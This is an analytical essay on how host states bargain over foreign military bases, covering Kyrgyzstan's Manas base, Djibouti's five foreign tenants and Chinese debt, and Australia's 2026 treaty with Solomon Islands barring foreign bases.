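Almazbek Atambayev won the presidency in October 2011 after promising to close the base when its lease ran out in 2014. In September 2012 Russia agreed to build the Kambarata-1 dam and several smaller ones, and to write off nearly $500 million in Kyrgyz debt. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that Russia had approved the dam deal after Kyrgyzstan extended the lease on a Russian military base and confirmed that the American one would close.

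NATO StratCom COE puts the debt at $489 million. This is close to the sum of the $180 million debt and the $300 million loan from the 2009 package, so Russia probably forgave both.

The Americans left on 3 June 2014. They had tried to delay the closure, but their combat mission in Afghanistan was due to end that December, and the base was worth less to them than it had been in 2009. Atambayev was also keeping a campaign promise, which made it harder for him to reopen the bargain as Bakiyev had done.

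Russia did not build the dam. In December 2015 it told Kyrgyzstan that it could not finance the project because of Russia's economic difficulties, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyzstan denounces hydro power project agreement with Russia*. Kyrgyzstan's parliament cancelled the deals the following month. Kyrgyzstan agreed to return the $37 million that Russian state firms had invested once it found a new investor, as RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan's Parliament Terminates Power-Plant Deals With Russia* reported.

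By October 2025 Kambarata-1 had become a $4.2 billion joint project with Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan (Jalolova, *Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan Move Forward with $4.2 Billion Kambarata-1 Hydropower Project*, 2025). Uzbekistan had strongly opposed the dam in 2009. The three governments were still negotiating their agreement in September 2026 (K-News, *В Алматы состоялся третий раунд трехсторонних переговоров по проекту Камбаратинской ГЭС-1*, 2026).

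If the 2012 write-off did include the $180 million debt, Kyrgyzstan eventually received just over a quarter of what Russia had offered in 2009.

### An auction, Russian pressure or an election

Many observers in 2009 thought that Bakiyev was auctioning the base. A senior official at US Central Command said that Kyrgyzstan was trying to play the two bidders off against each other. The Jamestown Foundation called the closure a bluff and reported that members of the regime were looking for a better American offer soon after the announcement. Bakiyev had also threatened to end cooperation in 2005, and had won a higher rent. This reading explains the result well, since both powers paid him.

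It accounts less well for how the dispute began. According to a 2009 memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, the closure followed no domestic debate, and Kyrgyzstan had not raised it in formal talks with the United States. A government that only wanted more rent would normally ask for it first. *Kyrgyzstan's Sharp Turn Toward Moscow*, a commentary in Russia's English-language Moscow Times, argued instead that Bishkek had tried hard to reach an agreement and that American arrogance had driven it away. The private talks don't settle the matter either, because Bekbolotov started them and had a large contract to lose. House committee staff could not establish why Maksim Bakiyev went along.

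Russian pressure is a better explanation of the first decision. Besides offering money, Russia could threaten the incomes of the many Kyrgyz who worked in Russia. After a new Russian law on migrant workers took effect in 2007, the speaker of the Kyrgyz parliament reportedly went to Moscow and proposed closing Manas in return for easier entry for Kyrgyz workers. Russian and pro-Russian media also campaigned against the base. Two years later Bakiyev announced the closure in Moscow, beside the Russian president, on the day Russia made its offer.

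But if he had been acting only under pressure, he would have carried out the closure. He may have underestimated how strongly Russia would respond, or assumed that it would tolerate a renamed base. Medvedev had given him some reason to assume this. The day after the announcement, Medvedev proposed that Russia and its allies let NATO send non-lethal supplies to Afghanistan overland.

The auction and pressure explanations are also compatible. Nexon argued the day after the announcement that Russian aid gave Kyrgyzstan an alternative to American money, and so more leverage over Washington, even if Russia attached no conditions to it. The offer raised Bakiyev's floor in the rent formula, so he could profit from threatening to close the base even if he had not planned the threat as a bluff.

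Bakiyev also faced an election on 23 July. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* on Kyrgyzstan forecast that growth would almost stop in 2009. Migrant workers were coming home from Russia, and the country had been short of energy for two winters. Closing the base was likely to please many voters, since almost half the respondents in a late-2008 survey saw it as a symbol of American ambitions for global domination. The Congressional Research Service suggested that he may later have decided the higher rent would help him more than closing the base.

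The election can explain both the closure and its reversal, so it is not strong evidence for either. The Jamestown Foundation thought Bakiyev would have won without the American deal. The election better explains why he needed cash quickly. Skrinnik said the Russian grant was meant to repair the budget before the vote. Because Bakiyev needed money by July, he had little reason to hold out for firmer guarantees on the dam.

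The evidence best fits an account in which Russia made a serious offer, Bakiyev accepted it because he needed the money, and he reversed his decision once he had been paid and the Americans had raised their bid. It does not show whether he intended to reverse it from the start.

### Uzbekistan's eviction of the Americans in 2005

Uzbekistan had removed American forces four years earlier without any comparable bidding. The United States had used the Karshi-Khanabad air base there for the war in Afghanistan. In 2005 it criticised the Uzbek government for repressing civilians, and that July Uzbekistan ended the basing agreement.

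Criticism from Washington seems to have been the trigger, but it may not have been the only cause. Earlier that month Uzbekistan had signed a declaration with Russia, China, Kyrgyzstan and two other Central Asian neighbours, calling on the coalition to decide when it would leave its bases in the region. Kyrgyzstan then bargained over the rent for its base.

Both governments were authoritarian, but they wanted different things from the Americans. Bakiyev's main complaint was about money, which Washington could supply. A higher rent does little to reassure a ruler who thinks the tenant's government is undermining him, because he may lose power and the benefits of the rent with it. A rival can then help to remove the tenant without spending much, by offering the ruler political support and staying silent about repression.

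Losing the Uzbek base also made it riskier for the United States to criticise Kyrgyzstan. Bakiyev won re-election in July 2009, a month after the new base agreement, in a vote the House committee report calls "deeply flawed". Some commentators believed he was using Manas to protect himself from American criticism.

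## Renting to rivals at the same time: Djibouti

In Kyrgyzstan, Russia kept its own base and wanted the Americans out. Djibouti, a country of about a million people in the Horn of Africa, has managed to rent to rival powers at the same time. France, the United States, Japan, Italy and China all have bases there. Together they pay more than $125 million a year in rent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Djibouti* (2025).

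Djibouti has almost no arable land and little industry, but it lies on the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait between the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. About 12 percent of the world's maritime trade normally passes through the strait. Landlocked Ethiopia, with more than 120 million people, sends over 90 percent of its trade through Djibouti's ports.

### How five tenants came to share one host

France ruled Djibouti until 1977 and kept troops there after independence. *Competition of Foreign Military Bases and the Survival Strategies of Djibouti* (Masuda, 2023) reports that the French garrison shrank from 4,300 troops in 1978 to 1,450, the minimum under a 2011 treaty. Relations also cooled after a French magistrate, Bernard Borrel, died in Djibouti in 1995 and his family accused the authorities of assassinating him. Masuda, who worked in Djibouti for Japan's aid agency, writes that the government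 came to see the risk of depending on France alone.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave Djibouti an alternative. President Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, offered the United States Camp Lemonnier, a former French Foreign Legion base, and US Marines began operating there in 2002. Piracy off Somalia later brought more navies to the area. In 2011 Japan opened its first overseas base since the Second World War, and Italy followed in 2013. German, Spanish and British personnel work from the French and American bases.

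China had patrolled against pirates since 2008. In 2014 it signed a defence agreement with Djibouti that helped its navy use the country's port, and in 2017 it opened its first overseas base there. Djibouti's foreign minister told the Financial Times in 2016 that China would pay $20 million a year for ten years, with an option for ten more, according to a summary in the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-PLA Navy*. The first term should therefore end in 2026 or 2027, depending on when the lease began.

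Masuda notes that Djibouti refused bases to Iran and Russia. E-International Relations' *Locating Africa in the Indo-Pacific* dates the Russian request to 2014 and suggests that Djibouti refused it at American urging.

### What the tenants pay

Djibouti's finance minister, Ilyas Dawaleh, listed the rents in 2017 (Al Jazeera, *‘Our geography is our oil’*). Masuda later compiled her own list from media reports.

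| Tenant | Base opened | Minister's figure, 2017 ($ million a year) | Masuda's figure ($ million a year) | Personnel, per Masuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2002 | 65 | 63 | 4,000 |
| France | Before 1977 | 30 | 40 | 1,450 |
| China | 2017 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Japan | 2011 | Just over 3 | 3.5 | 180 |
| Italy | 2013 | Just over 3 | 2.5 | 80 |
| Total | | Just over 121 | 129 | |

The French rent accounts for most of the difference between the totals. France and Djibouti renewed their defence pact in 2024, but Al Jazeera's report on the renewal does not include a new rent figure.

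The American figure of $63 million a year comes from a lease signed in May 2014, which doubled the payment. The lease runs for 20 years with an option for another ten, according to the American ambassador in the Council of American Ambassadors' *Good Things Come in Small Packages*, but the Hudson Institute's *Djibouti becomes a theater of geopolitical competition* gives ten years with an option for ten more. The ambassador is more likely to be right, because his embassy dealt with the lease directly and the Congressional Research Service also gives 20 years.

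Guelleh had asked for higher fees and for help with economic growth. The Obama administration promised to seek preferential treatment for Djiboutian companies in contracts at the base, and Congress authorised this in December 2014 under the name "Djibouti First". The year before, a new American contractor had laid off hundreds of Djiboutians at the base to bring in cheaper foreign workers, which led to weeks of strikes and protests (Miles and Blankenship 2016, *Djibouti's First, But Will it Last?*). By 2015 the ambassador put American payments in wages, fees and rent at more than $100 million a year.

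By then the United States also had $500 million of construction under way at the camp and planned another $350 million over five years. It had first secured the long lease at a stated rent, which is what a tenant worried about hold-up would want.

Masuda puts the total rent in 2012 at about $70 million, or 15 percent of the government's revenue and foreign donations. By 2020 it was $129 million, or 18 percent. The United States paid $33 million of the extra $59 million, and Japan, Italy and China paid the other $26 million. The 2012 total leaves out Japan, although its base had already opened. If competition caused the American increase, Djibouti gained more from that increase than from the newcomers' rents.

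### Why competition raised the American price

In *The Market for Foreign Bases* (2024), Joyce and Blankenship combine new data on American bases and compensation in Africa with qualitative evidence from Djibouti to test three ways competition could raise the price of access.

The first is denial, where a tenant pays more in order to keep its rivals out.

Competition can also reduce the influence a tenant gets for its money. A government with few lenders may grant the United States a lot of access in return for a $10 million aid programme. If China is lending the same government hundreds of millions, the programme matters less to it, and the United States has to offer more or accept less access.

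The third mechanism is information, since a host can learn what its site is worth from other powers' interest in it. In the earlier rent example, a host that thinks a base is worth $60 million a year to its tenant will settle for $35 million, even if the true value is $100 million. Once it learns the true value, it can ask for $55 million.

Joyce and Blankenship's findings suggest that Chinese economic incentives have made American ones less effective at securing access. They find that Djibouti's leaders demanded more from the United States as other powers sought bases there. They attribute this partly to American efforts to limit rivals' access and partly to Djibouti learning what its land was worth.

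Their 2016 article, which Joyce published as Renanah Miles, compares American and Chinese funding for Djibouti between 2010 and 2013. The United States gave more than $45 million in official development assistance, and China gave $10 million. Other official finance, most of it commercial in purpose, added $134 million to the Chinese figure and nothing to the American one, making China's total about three times as large.

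The 2014 lease fits the denial explanation fairly well. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States doubled its payment amid rumours that Russia wanted facilities in Djibouti. If the payment was meant to keep rivals out, it only partly worked. Russia stayed out, but China opened a base a few miles from Camp Lemonnier three years later.

The French rent fits the information explanation less well. By Masuda's figures, France paid $40 million in both 2012 and 2020, even though Italy and China opened bases in between. If Djibouti had simply learned that its land was worth more, it should have charged France more too. France may have been able to resist an increase because it is the only tenant with a treaty commitment to help defend the country.

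The American increase may have had other causes. Camp Lemonnier had grown steadily since the two governments' 2003 agreement, so Djibouti may have been charging more for a larger base. The strikes could also have strengthened its bargaining position. In the wider African data, it is hard to tell which came first, Chinese lending or reluctance to work with Washington. China may lend most to governments that were already less willing to do so, and American money would then look ineffective there even if nothing had crowded it out.

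Measuring the payments is hard too. On a Cato Institute podcast, Joyce and Blankenship discussed the lack of transparency about the American presence overseas. Camp Lemonnier is also the only enduring American base in Africa, so most comparisons must involve smaller or more temporary kinds of access.

### Whether many tenants protect the host

Having several tenants protects Djibouti's budget. In 2020 the United States paid about half the rent, more than any other tenant. Its payments made up roughly 9 percent of government revenue and donations, while China's made up under 3 percent. Djibouti could lose any one tenant and still have income from the others, which makes it easier to refuse a tenant's demand.

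The tenants also share an interest in keeping order. The Islamist group al-Shabaab, based in neighbouring Somalia, bombed a restaurant in the capital in May 2014. Masuda calls this the only terrorist attack in Djibouti for decades and credits American operations launched from the country for the rarity of attacks. But al-Shabaab said it had attacked because France was training Djiboutian soldiers to fight in Somalia, so hosting also helped make the country a target.

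Guelleh has probably benefited most. His opponents argue that the bases have shielded him from Western criticism, and his relatives hold senior posts in the ports and logistics industry. Djibouti's GDP per person is much higher than Ethiopia's or Somalia's, but the share of people below the national poverty line fell only from 23 percent in 2012 to 21 percent in 2017.

The tenants did little to protect Djibouti in its one recent border war. When Eritrean troops crossed the northern border in 2008, France and the United States had bases in Djibouti, but neither was keen to send troops to the border. Qatar, which had no base, mediated and sent soldiers to secure it. France, the only tenant that has promised to defend Djibouti, then tried to drop that commitment during the 2011 treaty talks, but Djibouti managed to keep it. Because Djibouti has five tenants, each may expect another to deal with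 an attack.

Having rival bases close together also creates problems. American officials said in 2018 that someone at the Chinese base had pointed lasers at US military aircraft several times, injuring pilots' eyes. China denied it. The US Defense Department has also accused Chinese personnel of flying drones to interfere with American flights and of trying to restrict the airspace over their base.

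American, French and other military aircraft also share two runways with civilian flights at the international airport. After an American aircraft crashed there in April 2018, Djibouti's government stopped US military flights until a joint investigation could show they were safe. US officials blamed poor air traffic control for several near misses.

Foreign bases are also vulnerable through their supplies. Khanna (2019), in *The Shifting Sands of Djibouti*, argues that the American, French and Japanese bases depend on ports that China controls. Russia's control of the fuel supply to the Manas air base gave it a similar advantage in Kyrgyzstan. A host that lets one tenant run its ports may no longer be able to guarantee the other tenants access.

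Djibouti also has to consider its neighbours when it decides what a tenant may do. During Ethiopia's civil war in late 2021, US military officials suggested that an attack on Ethiopia could be launched from Djibouti. Djibouti's foreign minister replied on Twitter that this was "not going to happen". Ethiopia accounts for roughly 80 percent of the goods that pass through Djibouti's ports, so an attack could have cost the country far more than the American rent. Masuda doubts that the government could have stopped one, since the foreign forces don't have to explain their operations to it.

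Miles and Blankenship warned that competition could make the United States pay more for lower-quality access. If restrictions and rival neighbours make the base less useful, a tenant should be willing to pay less for it, and the host loses some of the gain from having many bidders.

### Debt to one of the tenants

Rent is a small part of what China brought to Djibouti. Larry Andre, a former American ambassador, told Al Jazeera that the Chinese base was part of a "package deal" that included a new railway to Ethiopia. China's Export-Import Bank lent $1.2 billion for the railway, a multipurpose port and a water pipeline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Engagement in Djibouti* (2025). That is 60 times the annual rent for the base, which is next to the port.

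Many press reports have given a much larger figure, $14.4 billion. The National Interest's *China's Presence in Djibouti is Not a National Security Threat* traces it to a 2015 Agence France-Presse story about 14 planned projects, and finds that China provided only about $1.4 billion for major infrastructure.

Djibouti could not repay even the smaller sum on schedule. Its public external debt rose from under 34 percent of GDP in 2013 to 68 percent in 2023. The total, $2.6 billion, equals about 20 years' rent from all five tenants, and Chinese institutions hold over half of it. The cost of servicing the debt tripled, and in late 2022 Djibouti suspended its repayments to China. It secured a four-year moratorium in 2023.

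A tenant that is also the main creditor can offer debt relief instead of rent, or press for repayment when it wants a concession. American officials have worried about this for years, but so far there is limited evidence to support their fears. Djibouti stopped repaying China and still kept the American base, and its officials say they will not hand China the country's main container terminal.

China may have a better opportunity soon. The moratorium should end in about 2027, close to when the first term of China's base lease expires, so Beijing could negotiate over both together.

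### The seizure of the Doraleh container terminal

Djibouti has treated one foreign operator much more harshly than its military tenants. DP World, a port company owned by Dubai, built the Doraleh Container Terminal and ran it for almost a decade under a concession signed in 2006. The terminal is the country's largest employer and source of revenue.

In February 2018 the government seized the terminal, arguing that the agreement unfairly favoured DP World. It also nationalised the shares of Port de Djibouti SA, which held a majority stake in the terminal. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Merchants Group owned 23.5 percent of that company.

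DP World went to the London Court of International Arbitration, where a tribunal ruled in July 2018 that the concession was still valid. Djibouti kept the terminal. In 2019 it rejected an order to pay $474 million, according to Dawan Africa's *London court dismisses DP World’s $1 billion claim against Djibouti* (2025). DP World won a further $200 million in January 2022 for losses up to the end of 2020, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DP World wins latest judgement*. That is about $70 million a year from the seizure to the end of 2020, slightly more than the annual American rent for Camp Lemonnier.

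DP World asked an American court to confirm the $200 million award. Djibouti did not oppose the petition, and the court confirmed the award in 2024, but Djibouti still did not pay.

Both sides claimed to have won the last ruling, issued on 29 September 2025. DP World had sought nearly $1 billion from Port de Djibouti. The tribunal dismissed the claim and ordered DP World to pay the arbitration costs and $1.85 million of the port company's legal expenses, according to the Djiboutian government's statement in allAfrica's *Judicial Setback for DP World before the London Court of International Arbitration*. In the Dubai Media Office's *London Court confirms Djibouti acted illegally in seizing DP World-built terminal*, DP World stresses that the claim was dismissed because the government, rather than the port company, had caused the harm.

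The two accounts are compatible. DP World lost its case against the port company, but its earlier awards against the government still stood. Those awards came to about $685 million, nearly as much as the government's total revenue and donations in 2020, and Khaleej Times' *London court rules Djibouti illegally seized DP World port* reported that Djibouti had refused to pay them. DP World was also still pursuing claims of about $1 billion against the government and China Merchants.

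More than seven years after the seizure, Djibouti still had the terminal and its revenue. DP World could not take the quays away, and the government found other foreign firms to work with, including a Singaporean company it hired to expand the port's capacity. A container terminal can keep earning money after its operator leaves, but an empty military base brings in no rent, so Djibouti has much less reason to seize a base.

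The seizure did harm Djibouti. Its relations with the United Arab Emirates are poor, and DP World has been developing a competing port at Berbera in Somaliland, a self-governing breakaway region of Somalia. The unpaid awards may also deter other investors, but Saudi Arabia had gained a foothold in Djibouti's ports by January 2026, according to allAfrica's *Djibouti Wins Key Arbitration Case As Saudi Arabia Gains Port Foothold* (2026).

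### The Red Sea conflict and competition from Berbera

Fighting around the Red Sea has made Djibouti more useful and more exposed. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the Houthi movement in Yemen launched more than 520 attacks on shipping, targeting at least 176 vessels. Many companies sent their ships around southern Africa, but Djibouti gained business because shipping lines moved more cargo between vessels there as they changed their routes. This transshipment rose by 98 percent, according to IMF figures in allAfrica's *From Strategic Asset to Regional Fault Line* (2026). The IMF warned that the gain might not last, and it still considers Djibouti's debt unsustainable.

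The war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, increased the danger. The US embassy has repeatedly warned Americans to avoid the area around Camp Lemonnier because of threats to American interests. Djibouti markets itself to traders and foreign militaries as a safe place in an unstable region, and an attack on one of the bases would damage its business with all of them.

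Djibouti's customers are also looking at other sites. In January 2024 Ethiopia signed a memorandum with Somaliland on commercial and naval access to its coast. Somalia rejected the memorandum as a violation of its sovereignty, and Turkey later mediated a possible alternative. A second port would strengthen Ethiopia's position in talks with Djibouti over fees, even if Ethiopia kept using Djibouti's port.

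The United States could gain in the same way. Somaliland's leaders have offered it Berbera in return for recognition as an independent state, and some American analysts favour a presence there as a hedge against China's influence in Djibouti. But Al Jazeera reported in April 2026 that the United States still had no base there. Federico Donelli, who has written a book on the Red Sea rivalry, told Al Jazeera that the United States was content to stay in Djibouti because it had no better option. Borowicz (2022), an American officer at US Africa Command, also argued that Djibouti remained the best site in the region despite its rent and crowding.

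An American base at Berbera would anger Somalia, which still claims the territory, and the Houthis have already threatened Somaliland over a possible Israeli base. If the United States prepared a usable site there anyway, Camp Lemonnier would be worth less to it, and it should be willing to pay less rent. The current lease runs until 2034, so Djibouti may not feel the full effect until then.

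## Paying to keep a rival out: Solomon Islands

Australia has promised Solomon Islands about US$490 million over ten years. In security terms, it mainly gets a commitment that no foreign power will have a base there. At about US$49 million a year, this denial payment is more than three-quarters of the rent the United States pays for Camp Lemonnier, the base in Djibouti that it uses every day.

Solomon Islands has fewer than 900,000 people and lies about 2,000 kilometres north-east of Australia, on the sea route from Australia to the United States. It signed the treaty with Australia on 25 November 2026, four and a half years after signing a security pact with China.

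### From Taiwan to China

Solomon Islands had recognised Taiwan instead of China since 1983. Manasseh Sogavare became prime minister for the fourth time in April 2019, and in September his cabinet voted to switch. China already bought most of the country's exports, mainly logs, so the government had a commercial reason to do so. China also offered to replace the money Taiwan had long paid into funds that members of parliament spend in their own constituencies.

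The first alarm about a base came within days, when a Chinese company signed an agreement with a provincial government to lease Tulagi, an island with a deep natural harbour. The national attorney-general declared the lease unlawful the following month.

Malaita, the most populous province, rejected the switch, and its premier barred Chinese companies. In November 2021 protesters, many of them from Malaita, marched on parliament in the capital, Honiara, to demand Sogavare's resignation. Rioters then burned much of the city's Chinatown.

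Sogavare asked Australia for help under a security treaty the two countries had signed in 2017. Australian police and soldiers arrived within 24 hours, according to the Australian foreign ministry's page *Solomon Islands*. They stayed, with forces from three other Pacific countries, until August 2024.

In December 2021 Sogavare survived a motion of no confidence. The opposition leader, Matthew Wale, told parliament that the prime minister depended on a Chinese-backed fund to keep his majority. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation later reported that 39 of parliament's 50 members had received money from the fund.

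### The leaked draft and the signed pact

A draft security agreement between Solomon Islands and China appeared online in March 2022. It would have let Solomon Islands ask China for police, armed police or soldiers to keep order, protect lives and property, or help after disasters. Chinese ships could visit, take on supplies and stop over with Solomon Islands' consent. China could also use its forces to protect Chinese personnel and major projects in the country. Neither government could disclose the cooperation without the other's written consent.

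The draft was closer to a contingency access agreement than to a usual basing agreement. It contained no lease, rent or named site, and the host would decide each time whether to invite the forces in. But it set no limit on how many could come or how long they could stay. Ships that resupply regularly also need fuel tanks and warehouses, and Australian officials feared that these could grow into a base.

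Sogavare insisted that he had "no intention whatsoever" of asking China to build a military base. Australia sent a minister, Zed Seselja, to Honiara in April to ask him not to sign, as the Taipei Times (2022) reported. China announced the signing a few days later. In their *Joint Statement on Solomon Islands*, the Australian Foreign Minister and Seselja said Australia was "deeply disappointed" and complained that China and Solomon Islands had negotiated without transparency.

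Neither government has published the signed text, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it follows the draft. Wale, who became prime minister in May 2026, has since confirmed that it contains a non-disclosure clause. He told reporters in June that he had got a copy only a day before leaving for Canberra, after removing "certain people from key positions", according to IANS's *Solomon Islands to review security agreement with China* (2026).

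Secrecy also made the pact more alarming than a published one might have been. Australia had to plan for the worst terms the text could contain, and a tenant or payer that fears the worst will pay more to prevent it.

No Chinese base followed. China sent police trainers, and a Chinese navy hospital ship visited Honiara in August 2023. In 2022 a US Coast Guard vessel could not get permission to refuel there, and Sogavare then suspended foreign naval visits while his government revised its procedures. China may never have wanted a base, or Sogavare may have been unwilling to allow one. Foreign pressure may also have prevented one, since the White House had warned in April 2022 that it would respond to any permanent Chinese military presence.

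### What Australia offered

Australia made its first counter-offer in the week of the leak. It promised about A$22 million in budget support, a national radio network and a second outpost for patrol boats. It also extended the stay of its forces, but Sogavare still signed with China.

His successor, Jeremiah Manele, took office in 2024 and also kept the pact. That December Australia promised him A$190 million over four years to enlarge the police. *Royal Solomon Islands Police Force expansion*, a joint statement by Albanese and Manele, presented the expansion as a way of "reducing its reliance on external partners". A stronger local force would have less need of Australian police as well as Chinese police.

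In June 2026, Wale made his first foreign trip as prime minister to Canberra, where he and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, agreed to negotiate a comprehensive treaty. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Australia–Solomon Islands Leaders’ Meeting* records that Australia would give 200 million Solomon Islands dollars, or about A$35 million, during the talks. Reuters' report in the Daily Maverick (2026) describes a support package for high energy prices and cyclone damage.

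The price then rose sharply. In September the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published a message from Australia's high commissioner in Honiara to the deputy prime minister, outlining incentives worth almost A$1 billion. *Australia’s cash splash in Solomons will cost more than it delivers*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, reports that A$93 million of this would have gone to the constituencies of the 50 members of parliament. Each member would have had A$850,000 to spend by the end of 2026 and another A$1 million over the next two years. Neither government confirmed or denied the details.

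| Date | Prime minister | Australian offer | Amount (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Sogavare | Budget support, plus a patrol boat outpost and radio network | About 22 for the budget support |
| December 2024 | Manele | Police expansion over four years | 190 |
| June 2026 | Wale | Support during the treaty talks | 35 |
| September 2026 | Wale | Leaked treaty proposal | Almost 1,000 |
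| November 2026 | Wale | Treaty funding over ten years | 740 |

The final figure consists of A$670 million in grants and A$70 million in concessional loans, according to the Pacific Islands News Association's *Australia commits $740m to Solomon Islands under new treaty* (2026). The money will pay for free education, policing, border security and infrastructure. As with the American package for Manas, the total may overstate what the agreement added, because Australia was already Solomon Islands' largest donor and would probably have paid for some of this without a treaty.

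### The treaty of November 2026

Under the security terms in Article 5, Solomon Islands must not allow its territory to be used for any foreign military or security base. It must also keep its "sensitive infrastructure" free from militarisation, foreign interference and unauthorised access. Solomon Times' *Treaty with Australia rules out foreign bases and promises more work* (2026), which quotes the text, reports that "sensitive infrastructure" covers airports, ports, energy, and digital and telecommunications infrastructure.

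The base clause also applies to Australia. Australian federal police work alongside the local force, and Australia is helping to build a police academy in Honiara. If the treaty does not define a "security base", a later government could argue that the Australian presence breaches the clause.

The two leaders' joint statement called the absence of foreign bases Solomon Islands' "sovereign decision" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Australia, Solomon Islands sign sweeping pact*, 2026). This description makes the treaty clause easier to defend at home, but the clause itself is stricter because it creates an obligation to Australia, which the government can't reverse whenever it likes as it could its own decision.

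The treaty names Australia as Solomon Islands' "primary security partner". It also favours members of the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional body that includes Australia and New Zealand but not China or the United States. Albanese said it requires "prior consultation" on critical infrastructure and on security cooperation with countries outside the Forum, according to PINA's *Australia, Solomon Islands agree to security consultation clause in new treaty* (2026).

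Sogavare, who now leads the opposition, attacked these terms on 1 December. He said they allow countries such as China, Japan and the United States to help only where Forum members cannot meet a need. He called this "Friends to One, Others by Permission", according to Solomon Times' *Sogavare says Australia treaty contradicts "Friends to All" policy* (2026). He also objected that the restrictions fall mainly on Solomon Islands and that the treaty has no end date.

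"Permission" overstates the duty that Albanese described, because a government that must consult can still go ahead after hearing an objection. But the preference for Forum members limits the government's choice of partners more directly, and Australia could use the ten years of funding as leverage when it objects.

Part of what Solomon Islands gets is set out in Article 4, which requires Australia to provide budget support, help set up a sovereign wealth fund and contribute to its capital. The text gives no sums, and Article 10 leaves the two governments to draw up a financing plan together. Australia's pledge is therefore vaguer than the obligations it is paying for. The funding lasts ten years but the restrictions have no fixed end, so Solomon Islands will need a new agreement to keep receiving money after that.

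Australia also promised more places in its seasonal work scheme, longer visas and a visa office in Honiara. The treaty is not yet in force. Wale plans to put legislation before parliament in January or February 2027, and the governments must then exchange diplomatic notes.

The treaty does not by itself cancel the pact with China. Reuters' *Solomon Islands plans to replace China security pact with Australia treaty* (2026) relayed a Sydney Morning Herald report, based on unnamed sources, that Wale's government had told Beijing it would not renew the pact when it expires in April 2027. Wale would neither confirm nor deny this at the signing. He cited the non-disclosure clause and spoke of "ongoing discussions with China" (ABC News, *Solomon Islands signs treaty with Australia that checks China's influence*, 2026). China's foreign ministry did not answer the question directly either. A Chinese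 academic told the Global Times that the ministry's response was not a formal confirmation (Sun, *China stresses co-op with Solomon Islands not subject to third-party influence*, 2026).

Lowy Institute's *Power, influence and the Australia–Solomon Islands treaty* gives early 2028 as the pact's expiry date, which is probably a mistake, because a five-year pact signed in April 2022 would end in April 2027. Other reports mention a six-month notice period. If they are right, Wale had to give notice by about October 2026, after Australia had made its large offer but before it had signed anything.

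### Exclusion clauses in Australia's other agreements

Australia has negotiated similar limits with five other Pacific states since 2023. The clauses differ in how far they restrict the host, and several cover infrastructure as well as bases.

Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, accepted the strictest terms. Under the Falepili Union of 2023, it needs Australia's agreement for any arrangement with another state or organisation on security or defence matters. These include policing, border protection, cyber security, ports, telecommunications and energy, so Australia can block a port contract as well as a base. In return, Australia promised to defend Tuvalu against military aggression and to let up to 280 Tuvaluans a year settle in Australia, which matters greatly to a country threatened by rising seas.

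Nauru accepted a similar veto in December 2024. Australia must agree before third parties can become involved in Nauru's security, banking or telecommunications. The veto covers banking because Nauru's only bank was leaving and Australia helped find the replacement it needed. Australia also promised A$140 million over five years.

Papua New Guinea has more than ten million people and was in a better position to bargain. Its mutual defence treaty of October 2025 commits both countries not to make agreements with third parties that would compromise their ability to carry it out. This limits Australia too, at least on paper. Papua New Guinea also got its citizens access to jobs in Australia's armed forces. Those living permanently in Australia could apply from January 2026, with talks to follow on a wider recruitment route, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australia and Papua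 New Guinea sign Mutual Defence Treaty*.

Part of the money for Papua New Guinea came through rugby league. In 2024 Australia promised A$600 million over a decade, in a package that will put a Papua New Guinean team in Australia's rugby league competition. Australia can reportedly withdraw its support if Papua New Guinea makes a security deal with China. If so, Australia has kept the ability to stop paying, which Russia gave up by paying Bakiyev in advance.

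Fiji's terms are also reciprocal, but looser. Its Vuvale Union with Australia, published by DFAT, commits both countries to deal with third parties in infrastructure, technology and security in a way that "honours the Pacific Way" and protects the region's security. It lists a third party's military or security base as a possible threat. The two countries also signed a mutual defence alliance in July 2026, under which an attack on one counts as an attack on the other, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Pacific News Minute* (2026).

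Vanuatu held out longest over infrastructure. Its government put off signing the Nakamal Agreement in September 2025 because some ministers feared that the draft would limit their access to foreign funding for infrastructure. It signed in June 2026, after nine more months of talks. A poor country turns down substantial funding when it refuses a port or a power station, but it gives up little by promising not to host a base that nobody has offered to build.

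The Solomon Islands treaty falls between these models. It bans bases, but on infrastructure it gives Australia a right to be consulted rather than the veto Australia has under its treaty with Tuvalu. The United States has much stronger denial rights in its Compacts of Free Association with three other Pacific states.

Australia has a practical reason to want infrastructure covered, since keeping the Chinese company Huawei out of one project in Solomon Islands gave it no say over the next. In 2018 Australia paid most of the cost of an undersea internet cable to the country, after the Solomon Islands government had chosen Huawei to lay it. Four years later Sogavare's government borrowed US$66 million from a Chinese state bank so that Huawei could build 161 mobile phone towers.

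### Whether China bought the government

Many of Sogavare's critics concluded that China had bought him. The constituency money supports their view. China replaced Taiwan in funding a system that helps incumbents keep their seats, and members of parliament received payments in the year of a no-confidence vote.

The timing suggests that the 2022 pact had a different motive, which scholars call regime security: a government protecting itself from opponents at home, rather than the country from foreign enemies. China offered to replace Taiwan's money in 2019, but the draft pact appeared four months after rioters had tried to bring Sogavare down. The draft fits this motive well, because its first use was to let the prime minister call in foreign police and soldiers to restore order.

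Australia had already shown that it would send help, but Sogavare had reason not to rely on Australia alone. In 2006, during an earlier term, he expelled Australia's high commissioner, and police from the Australian-led mission then in the country raided his office. In 2022 he argued that the existing treaty with Australia was inadequate. China gave him a second source of help that was less likely to side with his opponents.

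Other writers emphasise that island governments pursue their own aims. *The China Alternative* (2021), a collection edited by Graeme Smith and Terence Wesley-Smith, treats China's growing role as a source of options that Pacific governments had lacked. On this view, Sogavare exploited the relationship at least as much as China did. He got police training, a stadium for the 2023 Pacific Games and far more attention from the United States, which reopened its embassy in Honiara that year after a 30-year absence.

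A government can choose freely and still be corrupt, because its choice may benefit the prime minister more than the public. Malaita's leaders also opposed China while the national government courted it.

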